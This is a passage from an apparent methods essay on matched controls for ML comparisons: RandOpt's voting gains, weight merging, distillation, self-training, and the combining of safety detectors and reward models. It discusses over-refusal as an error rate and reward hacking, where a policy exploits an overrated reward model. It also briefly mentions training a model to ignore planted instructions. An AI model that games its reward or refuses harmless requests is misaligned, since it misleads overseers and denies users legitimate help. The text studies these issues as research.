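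Gan and Isola explain the results by how common better models are among those with weights close to the original's. They argue that better models are so rare near a small model that finding one takes a clever search, while a large model is surrounded by a "thicket" of them. They made 500 noisy copies of each of several Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. As model size increased, the share of copies that did at least as well as the original rose from 0% to 64% on GSM8K and from 8% to 60% on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. The copies also tended to specialize, since the noise that helped most on one task often hurt performance on others.

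### Equal compute, but only in training

Gan and Isola compared RandOpt with three other ways of improving a trained model: PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies (ES). PPO and GRPO are reinforcement-learning methods, which reward the model for good answers and adjust its weights by gradient steps. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward, while GRPO compares several answers to the same question. Like RandOpt, ES adds random noise and scores the noisy copies, but it then moves the model towards the noise that scored well and repeats the process many times.

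All the methods were supposed to get the same training compute, but by the formulas and settings in the paper's appendix, PPO got about half as much as RandOpt, and GRPO got more than six times as much. RandOpt's search generates a million answers (5,000 × 200) but needs no backward passes, which take most of the compute in ordinary training.

The comparison did not match the compute used to answer questions. RandOpt generates 50 answers to each question and the PPO and GRPO models generate one, so after 20,000 questions from users, RandOpt has generated a million answers, as many as in its whole search. Gan and Isola acknowledge that a single answer puts PPO and GRPO at a disadvantage, but defend the comparison on the grounds that people currently use such models this way.

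They also ran the missing control. When PPO, GRPO and ES voted over 50 answers each, their accuracy on Countdown rose to about 79%, and the gap between the methods shrank as training went on. The model was OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, with which PPO scored 69% from one answer and RandOpt 85% from 50. The split from the first section gives

85 − 69 = (85 − 79) + (79 − 69) = 6 + 10

About ten of RandOpt's 16 points therefore come from voting. The remaining six are uncertain, because the paper's main results table lists ES with voting at only 75.6% on the same task, which would put RandOpt nine points ahead.

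That table covers six models and seven tasks. RandOpt beats a single answer from ES in 27 of the 42 comparisons. When ES also votes over 50 answers, it beats RandOpt in 26, loses in 15 and ties in one.

For some models, the published figures cover all four cells of the two-by-two design. Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, quote RandOpt's scores when only the best copy answers. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K.

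| | One answer | 50 answers combined | Gain from combining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ES | 71.7 | 80.4 | 8.7 |
| RandOpt | 67.9 | 76.4 | 8.5 |
| Gain from RandOpt | −3.8 | −4.0 | |

RandOpt leads by 4.7 points if 76.4 is compared with 71.7, but it is about four points worse in both columns. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, RandOpt gains more than ES from combining its copies' answers, but it still trails ES by 1.0 point with 50 answers, compared with 5.6 points with one.

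The 50 ES answers come from one trained model, so this is not strictly an ensemble-matched control. RandOpt gets its 50 models from a single search, but training 50 ES models would take 50 times the compute. Sampling one ES model 50 times matches RandOpt in both training compute and number of answers, which makes it the fairer test of what a lab could do with the same compute.

Later work has repeated the unequal comparison. In *Modular Norm RandOpt*, Yoshihara and Hamade (2026) scale the noise separately for each part of the network. With equal search budgets on Countdown, their best single copy scored 16.2% and ES scored 35.7%. A vote of 25 copies scored 39.1%, but they compared it with a single answer from ES.

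### Right answers in the wrong format

A model can also gain points without solving more problems. Gan and Isola's marking script for GSM8K expects the answer after a particular tag and can reject a correct number elsewhere. They divided RandOpt's gains with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model into questions that the original model had answered correctly but in the wrong format (19.0% of all questions) and questions that it had answered incorrectly (12.3%). RandOpt also got 0.7% of questions wrong that the original model had right. About 60% of RandOpt's gain therefore came from formatting. GRPO's gain also came largely from formatting.

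Gan and Isola call the 12.3% a gain in reasoning, but it comes from comparing a vote of 50 with a single answer, so it still includes the effect of combining answers. To separate that effect from the gain in reasoning, they would have to sort the gains from the original model's own majority vote in the same way.

### The same vote with noise elsewhere

If RandOpt works because there are experts near the model's weights, it should need noise in those weights. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, tested this by moving the noise out of the weights while keeping the selection and the vote. They first ran the original code on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and reproduced large gains, though the gain on GSM8K was 2.1 points instead of the 6.6 originally reported, mainly because the unperturbed model scored higher in their run.

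They then added noise to only one of the model's blocks, the successive layers that process the text. On Countdown, where noise in all the weights raised accuracy from 66.6% to 90.8%, noise in any single block gave much of that gain. Noise in just one component of the first block gave at least 85% of the gain.

The final ensemble changes no weights. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and, in these tests, writes the token with the highest score. Each member of the ensemble draws one random number per token, multiplies it by a noise scale, and adds the result to that token's score at every step of every answer. With a noise scale of 2, a token that draws +1 becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely relative to a token that draws 0. One member might then begin more sentences with "so" and another with "suppose", which can lead them to different solutions.

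The table gives accuracy for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. Both noise methods search 5,000 candidates and take a vote among the best 50. Plain voting samples the untouched model 50 times at a temperature of 0.7, with no search.

| Task | One answer | Noise in all weights | Noise in output scores | Plain voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (number puzzles) | 66.6 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.5 | 89.6 | 90.0 | 89.0 |
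| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 51.0 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 67.3 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 27.0 | 38.0 | 39.9 | 38.2 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 62.8 | 73.2 | 72.6 | 73.6 |
| ROCStories (putting sentences in order) | 64.0 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 64.2 |
| USPTO (classifying chemical reactions) | 28.6 | 42.6 | 39.8 | 36.3 |

On average, noise in all the weights gains 11.8 points over a single answer, noise in the output scores gains 12.0, and plain voting gains 10.4. Sampling the original model 50 times and voting therefore achieves nearly nine-tenths of RandOpt's gain for this model. Two-thirds of the rest comes from the chemistry task.

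Plain voting did much worse in the original paper, scoring 66.8% on Countdown with the same model, only two points above a single answer. Voting gains that little when the 50 answers are nearly identical, as they would be at a very low temperature, but the cause of the difference is uncertain. Readers of the original table would have concluded that voting accounts for almost none of the gain on this task, although it accounts for all of the gain in a better-run control.

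Across four models and seven tasks, the two kinds of noise were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 comparisons. Output noise was better in three and worse in three. The 22 results don't prove that the two are equally good, because some of the confidence intervals extend to about four points either way, and in three of the 22 neither method had learned anything about the task.

Those three are the Qwen models on the chemistry task, which asks for one of ten reaction types. Always naming the most common type scores 31.9%, and all three models scored exactly that with both kinds of noise, because selection had favoured copies that kept giving the most common answer. The 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 6.3% this way, and the 25.6-point rise could be mistaken for an improvement in chemistry. A lab can catch this by including a constant guess among its baselines, or by averaging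 accuracy over the ten types, so that a constant guess scores 10%.

Dufour and colleagues found something similar with images. On a bird-recognition test, output noise with selection raised accuracy on the worst-scoring group by 5.0 points, while noise in the network's weights raised it by 0.3. Directly adjusting the scores so that each class was predicted as often as it should be also gained 5.0 points, without noise or voting. When the labelled data mainly show how common each answer is, this adjustment is a baseline that takes less compute and is harder to beat.

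The paper's headline comparison also needs some care. In the introduction, output noise beats weight noise on MATH-500 by 81.3% to 74.7%, with 1,000 candidates for each method. With 5,000 candidates, weight noise reached 80.7%. These runs also allowed longer answers, which alone raised the original model's single-answer score from 51.0% to 63.3%.

### Diversity, selection and voting

RandOpt adds noise to copies of a model to make them differ, discards the bad ones, and merges the remaining copies' answers by voting. A lab can test each of these three steps by changing it and leaving the other two alone.

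| Ingredient | Control | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | Put the noise in one block or in the output scores | Selection and the vote |
| Selection | Take 50 noisy copies at random instead of the best 50 | The noise and the vote |
| Voting | Use only the best copy | The noise and selection |

Voting has the largest effect. When Cendra and colleagues ran RandOpt on Countdown with 1,000 perturbed copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, the original model scored 15.5% and the best copy 18.9%. A vote of the best 20 copies scored 50.1%. Voting can raise accuracy this much when the copies' wrong answers differ from one another.

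Selection does much less for OLMo. On Countdown, the best copy that Dufour and colleagues found beat the original by 11 points on the 200 selection questions but by only 2.4 on new ones. A sample of the selected copies averaged 69.7% on new questions, compared with 69.4% for random copies. With thousands of candidates and only 200 questions, many of the top scores are due to luck. Cendra and colleagues saw the same pattern with a smaller model on GSM8K, where the top candidates' scores rose from about 80% to 88% on the selection questions but stayed near 68% on the test.

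Plain voting removes selection, but it also changes the source of diversity, so it doesn't isolate the effect of selection. Ordinary sampling makes new random choices at every token, so a lab can't use a sample's success on one question to predict success on the next. A noisy copy keeps the same noise from question to question, which makes selection possible. The vote of 50 random copies is therefore the cleaner control, and it needs no further search once a lab has made the copies.

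Selection matters more with weaker models, because voting needs a filter when most samples are bad. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, plain voting scored 24.9%, weight noise 33.2% and output noise 40.4%. On programming tasks, plain voting cut the smallest Qwen model's accuracy from 27.0% to 11.8%, while both kinds of noise kept it at 27% or slightly above. In mathematics, however, plain voting beat weight noise on GSM8K and MATH-500 with all three Qwen models.

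Part of this advantage may come from choosing the right amount of randomness. The selection step can choose among several noise scales, and with the Qwen models it mostly chose the smallest scale of output noise available. Plain voting was fixed at a temperature of 0.7. In a related test on Countdown, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 34.3% with plain voting at a temperature of 0.12, close to the 37.4% from weight noise. Dufour and colleagues found that temperature by looking at test scores, which biases the comparison in favor of plain voting. A fair control would choose the temperature on the same 200 questions that RandOpt uses for selection.

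The source of diversity can matter too. Yoshihara and Hamade changed only how the noise was spread over the weights, keeping selection and a vote of 25 the same. With 100 candidates, this raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score from 68.4% to 74.2%. The improved noise still has to beat plain voting, which scored 79.2% with 50 answers from the same model in Dufour and colleagues' tests.

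### What remains of the original claim

RandOpt's gains over a single answer are real and reproducible. But the controls remove the evidence that it trains better models than reinforcement learning or ES, because most of its published lead came from letting it use 50 answers. Gan and Isola used RandOpt as a probe to show that improving a model becomes easy after enough pretraining, and they said they weren't promoting it as a superior method.

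The claim about nearby experts is harder to judge. Dufour and colleagues show that the gains don't require such experts, but say that useful structure near the weights may still exist. Even randomly perturbed copies of OLMo averaged 1.7 points more than the original on Countdown, which fits the idea that slightly better copies are common but is much weaker support for calling them experts. The language experiments by Dufour and colleagues also stop at 7 billion parameters, whereas Gan and Isola found the densest thickets at 32 billion.

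Dufour and colleagues argue that weight noise works mainly by shifting the output scores. For small noise, a linear approximation of those shifts predicted 89.7% of the cases in which noise changed the model's preferred token. At twice that noise scale, it predicted 75.9%. RandOpt uses up to three times the original scale, so the argument covers only part of its range. More convincingly, combining both kinds of noise did no better than the stronger kind alone in nine of 12 tests.

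The best remaining evidence for weight noise is the chemistry task with OLMo, where it beat output noise by 2.8 points. In a separate run, it also led by 29.7% to 26.7% when every reaction type counted equally. This is only one task, but the expert hypothesis predicts this kind of result, and a better guess at the most common answer can't explain it.

Even if experts are common, finding a good one may be difficult. *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes* (2026) compared selected noisy copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with simpler fixed alternatives on four sets of Countdown puzzles. The alternatives did better on two sets and worse on the other two. Choosing copies by their test scores gave better results, but a lab can't do that in practice.

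*Iterative RandOpt* (Gan and Isola, 2026), a follow-up to the original paper, comes closest to answering the objection about unequal votes. It appeared before the re-examination, so it isn't a reply to it. Gan and Isola repeat the search four times and distil the result into one model, so that model and the ES model each give one answer per question. With OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, the distilled model scored 92.87%, while ES levelled off just below 89% with the same training compute. This is a better comparison than the original one, but it covers one model and one task, and the distilled model may have kept some of the gain from voting. The matching control would be an ES model distilled from its own majority answers.

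## When the result is a single merged or distilled model

A lab that releases one model may still need an ensemble-matched control, because part of an ensemble's gain can pass into a single model through weight averaging, distillation or training on the ensemble's answers. This applies even though the released model and the baseline each give one answer using the same amount of compute.

Take the second invented lab again. Its old recipe scored 60 with one model and 66 with five, and its new recipe scored 61 and 68. Suppose the lab distils each group of five into one student, and each student keeps four-fifths of the gain from combining. The student of the new models scores 61 + 0.8 × 7 = 66.6, and the student of the old models scores 60 + 0.8 × 6 = 64.8. Compared with an ordinary single model, the new student's gain is

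66.6 − 60 = (66.6 − 64.8) + (64.8 − 60) = 1.8 + 4.8

Nearly three-quarters of the gain comes from using five teachers, but a reader has no reason to suspect this because the two models are the same size and take the same compute to run.

### Averaging weights

If the new method averages the weights of K models, the control uses the same rule to average the weights of K models trained with the old recipe from different seeds. Averaging takes seconds, so almost all of the compute goes into training the models.

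Weight averaging can approximate an ensemble because fine-tuning changes a model's weights very little. When the changes are small, the model's outputs change roughly in proportion to them, so a model with averaged weights gives roughly the average of the ensemble members' outputs.

When two networks' weights are far apart, averaging the weights no longer approximates averaging the outputs. For example, a tiny network can compute the absolute value of x with two units. One multiplies x by 1 and the other by −1, each outputs its result if positive and 0 otherwise, and the network adds the two outputs. A second network does the same with its units in the opposite order. Averaging the two networks' outputs still gives the right answer, but averaging their weights makes both units multiply x by 0, so the merged network outputs zero for every x.

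Models that share a starting point mostly avoid this problem. Ablin, Katharopoulos and colleagues (2025) write in *Soup-of-Experts* that merging works only for fine-tuned versions of the same base model that are not too far apart. Khan and colleagues checked this on Laya, their multiple-choice model, by testing nine mixtures of two plain seeds fine-tuned from one checkpoint. No mixture's accuracy fell more than 0.7 points below the average of the two seeds.

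For weight averaging, the control has to branch from the same checkpoint as the new models. Averaging seeds that share no training would usually produce a useless model, which any new method would beat. This differs from an ensemble that combines outputs, where shared training makes the control too weak.

### Merged specialists against joint training

In *Altair-Nidhogg*, Khan and colleagues compared merging with the two obvious alternatives, training one model on all the data and combining the specialists' outputs. Four of their specialists each learned a measurable skill: coping with renamed answer options, sorting requests to a human-resources department, ignoring instructions planted in the text, and reading long padded documents. The researchers measured the share of each specialist's gain that a merged model keeps:

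share kept = (merged model − plain model) / (specialist − plain model)

The table gives the average share over the four skills, along with accuracy on 743 general questions.

| Model | General accuracy | Share of gains kept | Models run per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 92.6% | 0% | 1 |
| Four specialists, weights averaged | 94.3% | 52% | 1 |
| Four specialists, merged by TIES | 94.1% | 64% | 1 |
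| Four specialists, full changes added together | 83.6% | 42% | 1 |
| Four specialists, probabilities averaged | 94.6% | 28% | 4 |
| Four specialists, most confident one answers | 95.0% | 54% | 4 |
| One model trained on all the data, two seeds | 92.9%, 93.5% | 120%, 116% | 1 |

TIES is a merging rule that keeps only the largest changes from each specialist, picks a direction (up or down) for each weight, and averages the changes in that direction.

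Joint training clearly beat merging on the four skills. It kept more than 100% of the specialists' gains because the joint model trained on every specialist's extra examples, while each specialist trained only on its own. It also took less training, with 5,544 examples per pass through the data, compared with 13,998 for the four specialists together. But merging lets a lab add a specialist later without retraining everything, or combine models whose training data it doesn't have.

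Across six versions, the output ensembles kept 26% to 54% of the gains, so running all the models was no better than merging them. If three of the four models in an ensemble lack a skill, they can outvote the one that has it. Averaging the weights kept more of the skills than averaging the probabilities did.

On general accuracy, however, the merged specialists beat the plain model by 1.7 points. The control for this gain comes from the four plain seeds.

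| | Single models, on average | Four averaged into one | Gain from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recipe | 92.1 | 92.5 | 0.3 |
| Specialist recipes | 93.0 | 94.3 | 1.3 |
| Gain from specialists | 0.9 | 1.8 | |

(The 0.3 comes from unrounded scores.) Merging plain seeds gained little or nothing, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to +1.3 points, so ordinary weight averaging doesn't explain the specialists' lead. Extra data might explain it, because each specialist trained on 16 to 27% more examples than the plain models. A cleaner control would train the plain seeds on the same number of extra ordinary examples.

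Khan and colleagues did not run an output ensemble of plain seeds, so the 94.6% from averaging the specialists' probabilities has no matched baseline. The averaged plain seeds are only a rough substitute.

### Specialists that differ no more than seeds

In weight space, the four specialists are only 1.06 to 1.11 times as far from the plain Laya model as a second plain model trained with a different seed is, so distance alone hardly distinguishes a specialist from a plain model trained with another seed.

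To separate the recipe's effect from noise, Khan and colleagues trained one specialist recipe with several seeds and subtracted from each run the plain model with the same seed number. The cosine between two of these differences would be 1 if the recipe always made the same change and about 0 if everything were noise. It was 0.04 for this recipe and 0.02 for a second one. The researchers estimate that only about 3% of a specialist's squared change comes from its recipe. Even this is uncertain, because pairs from different recipes also had a cosine of 0.02.

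Subtracting the same plain model from every specialist makes their changes look more alike than they are. If three runs, a, b and c, make independent changes of equal size, the differences a − c and b − c have a cosine of 1/2, because both contain −c. Measured this way, the specialists' changes had an average cosine of 0.45 and those of plain seeds had 0.50, so the specialists' 0.45 is no evidence of shared learning.

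The small recipe-specific part still has a large effect on performance. On questions with renamed options, the specialist scored 82.3% and the plain model 32.7%. A recipe's effect can therefore be clear in a test of skills even when it barely shows up in a comparison of weights.

Seed noise affects the skill scores too. Another plain seed scored 44.8% on the renamed options, so it gets 24% of a specialist's gain under the formula above, even though it had no specialist training. Replacing one specialist with another seed of the same recipe changed the average kept share by up to 8 points when the weights were averaged and up to 23 points when the full changes were added together. A lab should use the average of several plain seeds as the baseline for these shares and repeat the merge with different specialist seeds.

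### The same comparison with larger models

In *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) compared specialist models, joint training and merging for customer support. They trained more than 200 models, starting from 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on tasks such as recognising a customer's intent, summarising a call and deciding whether to use a tool.

Jointly trained models performed nearly as well as separate specialists. On the four public tasks, they scored an average of 1.2 points lower than the specialists across the 13 starting models, and never more than 2.8 points lower. On four tasks from the company's own calls, the two approaches scored within 2.5 points of each other for 12 of the 13 starting models. Merging several specialists with TIES did not match joint training, and adding a fourth specialist to a merge of three did not raise the average score.

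This conclusion doesn't need an ensemble-matched control, because the merged model lost even though it may have benefited from combining several models and its competitor could not have. If the merged specialists had won, the researchers would have had to merge an equal number of models trained with the joint recipe from different seeds before attributing the win to specialisation. They merged specialists with each other and with their base models, but didn't merge models trained with the same recipe from different seeds.

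Another useful control is to merge each specialist with its base model. Laskar and colleagues did this by averaging the two models' weights equally. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on the public tasks, merging lowered the score on the specialist's own task by 0.2 points and raised the score on the other tasks by 6.9 points. Qwen3.5-9B improved on both, by 1.0 and 13.1 points. Smaller models lost more on the specialist's own task, and the smallest lost 9.6 points there in the company's data.

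Averaging the weights of several specialist models also moves each one back towards the base model they were all trained from. This alone could make the merged model do better than a single specialist on unfamiliar tasks, even if the other specialists contributed nothing. Averaging one specialist with the base model tests for this without any new training.

Khan and colleagues ran a version of this test by moving the plain model halfway towards one specialist, then adding half of a second specialist's change. Adding the second specialist improved the model's performance at the first one's skill by 1.4 points on average, and the difference was statistically clear in only two of the 12 pairings. Most of the skill in a merged pair came from including half of the relevant specialist's change.

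### Distilling an ensemble

For distillation, the control is a student of the same size that learns from K models trained the ordinary way instead of K trained with the new method. Both students need the same starting weights, prompts, number of teacher answers, filter and training steps. Otherwise the lab may be comparing two distillation procedures rather than two training methods.

A student distilled from one ordinary model is also worth training as a control, because distillation can help even without an ensemble. In Kim and colleagues' experiments with 200 million tokens of text, the teacher wrote new text without a prompt, and a fresh student trained on a mixture of this text and the original. Each student and each member of the teacher ensemble had 300 million parameters.

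| System | Parameters in use | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary model | 300 million | 3.57 |
| Student of one model | 300 million | about 3.43 |
| Student of eight models | 300 million | 3.36 |
| The eight models combined | 2.4 billion | 3.32 |

The student distilled from an ensemble of eight models kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement at an eighth of its size, and it matched a plain ensemble of four. Its teachers differed only by seed, so it is an example of the control that a new training method would have to beat.

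However, distilling one model into a student lowered the loss by about 0.14, two-thirds of the 0.21 reduction from distilling eight. The seven extra teachers account for the other 0.07. A paper that compared only the first and third rows could easily credit all 0.21 to the ensemble.

A student can do better than a teacher of its own size that learned from the same text. Kim and colleagues cite Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation that a fresh student learns some features by itself and others from its teacher, much as if the two had formed an ensemble. If this is right, even distillation from one teacher contains a small combining effect. A lab should therefore use both the student of one ordinary model, to measure what distillation adds, and the student of K ordinary models, to measure what the new recipe adds.

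### The distilled RandOpt models

The distilled version of RandOpt, the method that votes over 50 noisy copies of a model, has neither control. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola had the 50 selected copies write 25,000 answers to 500 school math questions. Gan and Isola kept the harder questions, those on which more than half of eight trial answers were wrong, and trained the original model on the copies' answers for two passes. They estimate that this added only about 2% to the compute used by the search.

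| Accuracy on GSM8K | Original model | Distilled model | Vote of 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 58.8% | 74.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 79.8% | 84.3% | 87.1% |

The distilled models kept 91% of the ensemble's gain at the smaller size and 62% at the larger. They need only one answer per question, which removes the main practical objection to RandOpt. These results don't establish that the noisy copies were good teachers, because the original model could also have written 50 answers to each of the 500 questions and trained on them after the same filtering. In Dufour and colleagues' tests, a plain vote over the smaller model's answers beat the RandOpt ensemble, so the original model's own answers might teach it just as well.

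Some of the 16-point rise at the smaller size may also come from better formatting, as with RandOpt itself, since a model can learn the format from almost any set of well-formatted answers. Marking can affect the score more than distillation does. The paper's breakdown of gains by type implies a score of about 56% for the original 3-billion-parameter model, while the table lists 79.8%, presumably because the breakdown used stricter marking. A fair comparison needs the same marking for all the students and the original model, and one student trained on ordinary answers in the correct format.

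### Training on the ensemble's own answers

In self-training, a model learns from answers that it or related models produced, without human labels. An ensemble can supply these answers by majority vote or by averaging its members' predictions. Both the extra training and the ensemble's better answers can raise scores, so the first control is to give a single model the same amount of further training on its own answers.

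Aharon, Shaki and Kraus (2026) ran this control in *Ensemble Self-Training for Unsupervised Machine Translation*. Their models learn to translate without being given any translated sentences. A model translates a sentence into the other language, then learns to recover the original from its own translation, which risks training it on its own mistakes.

To reduce this danger, the researchers trained up to ten models on the same pair of languages, adding a different third language for each so that they would make different errors. The models then translated sentences together by averaging their scores for each next token, and every model trained on the resulting translations. Only one model is deployed. The baseline was the best of the original models, trained for the same number of further steps with the same settings, but on its own translations.

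The table gives the results with ten models, scored by chrF. This metric measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much a translation's short character sequences overlap with those of a reference translation.

| Direction and model | Best model at the start | After training on its own translations | Best model after training on the ensemble's |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Polish, Llama-3.2-1B | 17.70 | 18.93 | 21.99 |
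| Polish to English, Llama-3.2-1B | 22.35 | 22.80 | 24.25 |
| English to French, Qwen3-1.7B | 56.14 | 56.67 | 57.57 |
| French to English, Qwen3-1.7B | 57.09 | 57.28 | 57.35 |

The English-to-Polish score rose by 4.29 points, of which 1.23 came from further training alone and 3.06 from learning from the ensemble. Without the further-training baseline, the method's gain would have looked 40% larger. Across all models and ensemble sizes, the gain over that baseline averaged 1.7 points for translation from English, 0.67 for translation into English and 1.19 overall.

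Choosing the best of ten models at the end could have inflated these gains, but it explains little of the Polish result. After training on the ensemble's translations, the average model scored 21.45, far above the baseline's 18.93. From French to English with the larger model, the average showed effectively no gain, at 57.29 against 57.28.

Before this stage, the ensemble scored 0.33 points more than its average member but about 0.35 less than its best one. Aharon and colleagues explain that the ensemble's translations first improve the weaker models, which makes the ensemble better, and eventually the best model learns from it too. A lab therefore can't rule out a combining effect just because its ensemble starts out behind its best model.

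The paper reports a p-value of about 1 in 100,000 for the overall gain, but this overstates the evidence because the test treats 18 related comparisons as independent. The comparisons come from only three base models, the larger ensembles contain the smaller ones, and several comparisons share a baseline score. The gains were positive in every pair, but the same result from 18 independent experiments would be much stronger evidence.

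The baseline matches the further training of one model, not the total compute for all ten, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of models. A larger single model might have been a better use of that compute. The study also cannot show whether the different third languages helped. To test that, ten models that share a third language and differ only in their seeds would have to translate together and train on the results in the same way. If they improved as much, the method would still work, but a lab could skip the extra languages.

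The same design applies to training on voted answers to mathematics questions. If a new method trains a model on the majority answers of K new models, the control trains the same model on the majority answers of K old models, using the same questions and the same rule for discarding close votes. A second control trains it on single answers from one old model. Voting changes which questions remain after filtering and how many labels are correct, so the lab should report the number of questions kept and the number of correct labels for each arm.

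### Several domain teachers, one student

Large labs now distil ten or more domain specialists into one student model, as in *DeepSeek-V4* and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report*. How to interpret a gain in such a model depends on the baseline it is compared with.

| Baseline | What the student's lead over it includes |
|---|---|
| The same student before distillation | Extra training, distillation, several teachers and specialisation |
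| A student of one general teacher | Several teachers and specialisation |
| A student of K general teachers with different seeds | Specialisation |
| One model trained directly on all the domains | The whole detour through separate teachers |

Each general teacher should get as much training as a specialist, but on all the domains. All the students should then train on the same prompts for the same number of steps.

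How much of the lead comes from combining teachers depends on how the teachers are used. If the student imitates the average of all the teachers' predictions on every prompt, it learns from an ensemble, and the control should average the same number of general teachers. If each prompt goes only to the teacher for its domain, the student never sees an averaged prediction, and the combining effect is probably much smaller. The control should then send each prompt to one of the general teachers, though a single general teacher may be nearly as good a control and would take far less compute to train than a full set.

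A lab can test this on a small scale before training a dozen general teachers. With two domains, it needs two specialists and two general models, and each pair teaches one student. Either general model can also teach a third student on its own, which takes little extra compute.

Joint training, where one model is trained on all the domains, is the baseline to run first. It needs only one training run, and it beat merged specialists in Laya and in the customer-support models. Those two results don't show that it would also beat a student distilled from domain teachers. Distillation may do better than merging, because the student learns from each teacher's answers and the teachers' weights don't have to be averaged. But if the jointly trained model does as well as the student, the lab doesn't need the teachers, however much they improved on its previous model.

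## Comparing safety training recipes

A mathematics test gives one score, but a safety test has to measure both how often a model lets dangerous requests through and how often it blocks harmless ones. The second error is called over-refusal when the model itself declines to answer. A model that refuses everything never lets a dangerous request through. The rule for combining an ensemble's outputs trades one kind of error for the other, so it can make a recipe look safer with no change in training.

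Suppose three detectors each flag 70% of dangerous requests and 5% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent. If one flag is enough to block a request, a dangerous request gets through only when all three detectors miss it, which happens with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. A harmless request gets through with probability 0.95³ = 0.857.

| Rule | Dangerous requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
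|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 70% | 5% |
| Block if any of the three flags | 97.3% | 14.3% |
| Block if a majority flags | 78.4% | 0.7% |
| Block only if all three flag | 34.3% | 0.01% |

If 100 out of 10,000 requests are dangerous, blocking on any flag stops 97 of them, along with about 1,410 harmless requests. The majority rule stops 78 of them, along with about 70 harmless requests. A lab that used the any-flag rule for its new detectors and the majority rule for its old ones would report a detection gain of 19 percentage points even if the detectors were identical.

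Recipes have to be compared at an equal false-alarm or over-refusal rate, even when both sides use the same rule, because one recipe may produce models that flag more readily. Applying the any-flag rule to a random 31.6% of requests and the majority rule to the rest gives the three detectors a 5% false-alarm rate, and they then block 84.4% of dangerous requests. Combining them therefore gains 14.4 points at an equal false-alarm rate, about half of the 27.3 points that the any-flag rule seems to give. Most real detectors produce a score, so a lab can match the rates more simply by moving the threshold.

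### Thresholds on both sides

*Baszta*, the classifier of unsafe Polish text, shows how much the threshold matters. Its developers compared it with Sójka, an existing classifier of about the same size, on five categories, including hate, crime and self-harm. They used F1, which combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are right. Macro-F1 averages F1 over the categories, while micro-F1 is calculated from all the decisions pooled together.

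Baszta led Sójka on macro-F1, 0.699 to 0.619, when its thresholds were tuned and Sójka's were left at the default. When the developers tuned both systems on the same examples, Sójka led 0.782 to 0.712. That difference is also uncertain, partly because one category has only four positive examples. The 95% interval for Baszta's score minus Sójka's runs from −0.263 to +0.046.

A second problem was the test set, in which 505 of the 520 prompts concern crime and none is safe. A classifier that flags crime on every input scores 0.910 on micro-F1, above Sójka's 0.903 and close to Baszta's 0.929. With thresholds tuned on this set, Baszta also flagged every safe text. When the developers tuned the same model on a balanced set, it flagged only 5.5% of safe texts, but its macro-F1 on the crime-heavy set fell from 0.700 to 0.496. A lab therefore needs harmless requests in both the data it uses to set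 thresholds and the final test.

### Combining reward models

A safety recipe can also use several reward models during training to score a language model's answers. A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers that people have ranked. The lab can then train the language model towards high scores with reinforcement learning, or use best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Both methods tend to find answers that the reward model overrates. Eventually the score keeps rising while the real quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking.

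If reward models overrate different answers, combining them should help. For example, three reward models might score one answer 2, 2 and 2, and another 5, 2 and 0.5.

| Combining rule | First answer | Second answer | Chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 2.5 | Second |
| Minimum | 2 | 0.5 | First |
| Mean minus half the variance | 2 | 0.75 | First |

The minimum and the variance penalty are cautious rules because neither lets a high score from one model determine the result. A fourth option is to average the models' weights.

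Taking the minimum score across reward models works only if the models share a zero point. Ranked pairs determine only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so a reward model could add 10 to both scores and fit the data equally well. That model would then have no effect on the minimum for that prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

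### Five seeds and one gold model

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty. They used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters instead of human judges, first to rank the training pairs and later to grade the results. They trained much smaller reward models on its rankings. In some experiments they flipped a quarter of the rankings to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

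Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data with different seeds. The baseline was the average result of using each of the five alone, so the comparison measures the combining effect directly. With reward models of 44 million parameters and best-of-n, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean rankings and up to about 75% with noisy ones. (The abstract says 70%.)

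The plain mean is the ensemble-matched control for the two cautious rules because it uses the same five members. With clean rankings, the mean showed no overoptimisation, so the cautious rules had little to improve. With noisy rankings, the mean overoptimised and the cautious rules did not, so the case for caution rests on these experiments, which are also the more realistic ones. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) still describes the two cautious rules as the more effective ways to combine reward models.

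The study has no parameter-matched control. Five models of 44 million parameters each have 220 million in total, but the next larger model that Coste and colleagues tested had 1.3 billion. They found that ensembles still helped at that size, and they point out that fine-tuning five copies of an existing model takes much less compute than pretraining a larger one. Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and ensembles of five did about as well as ensembles of four.

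### Where the differences come from

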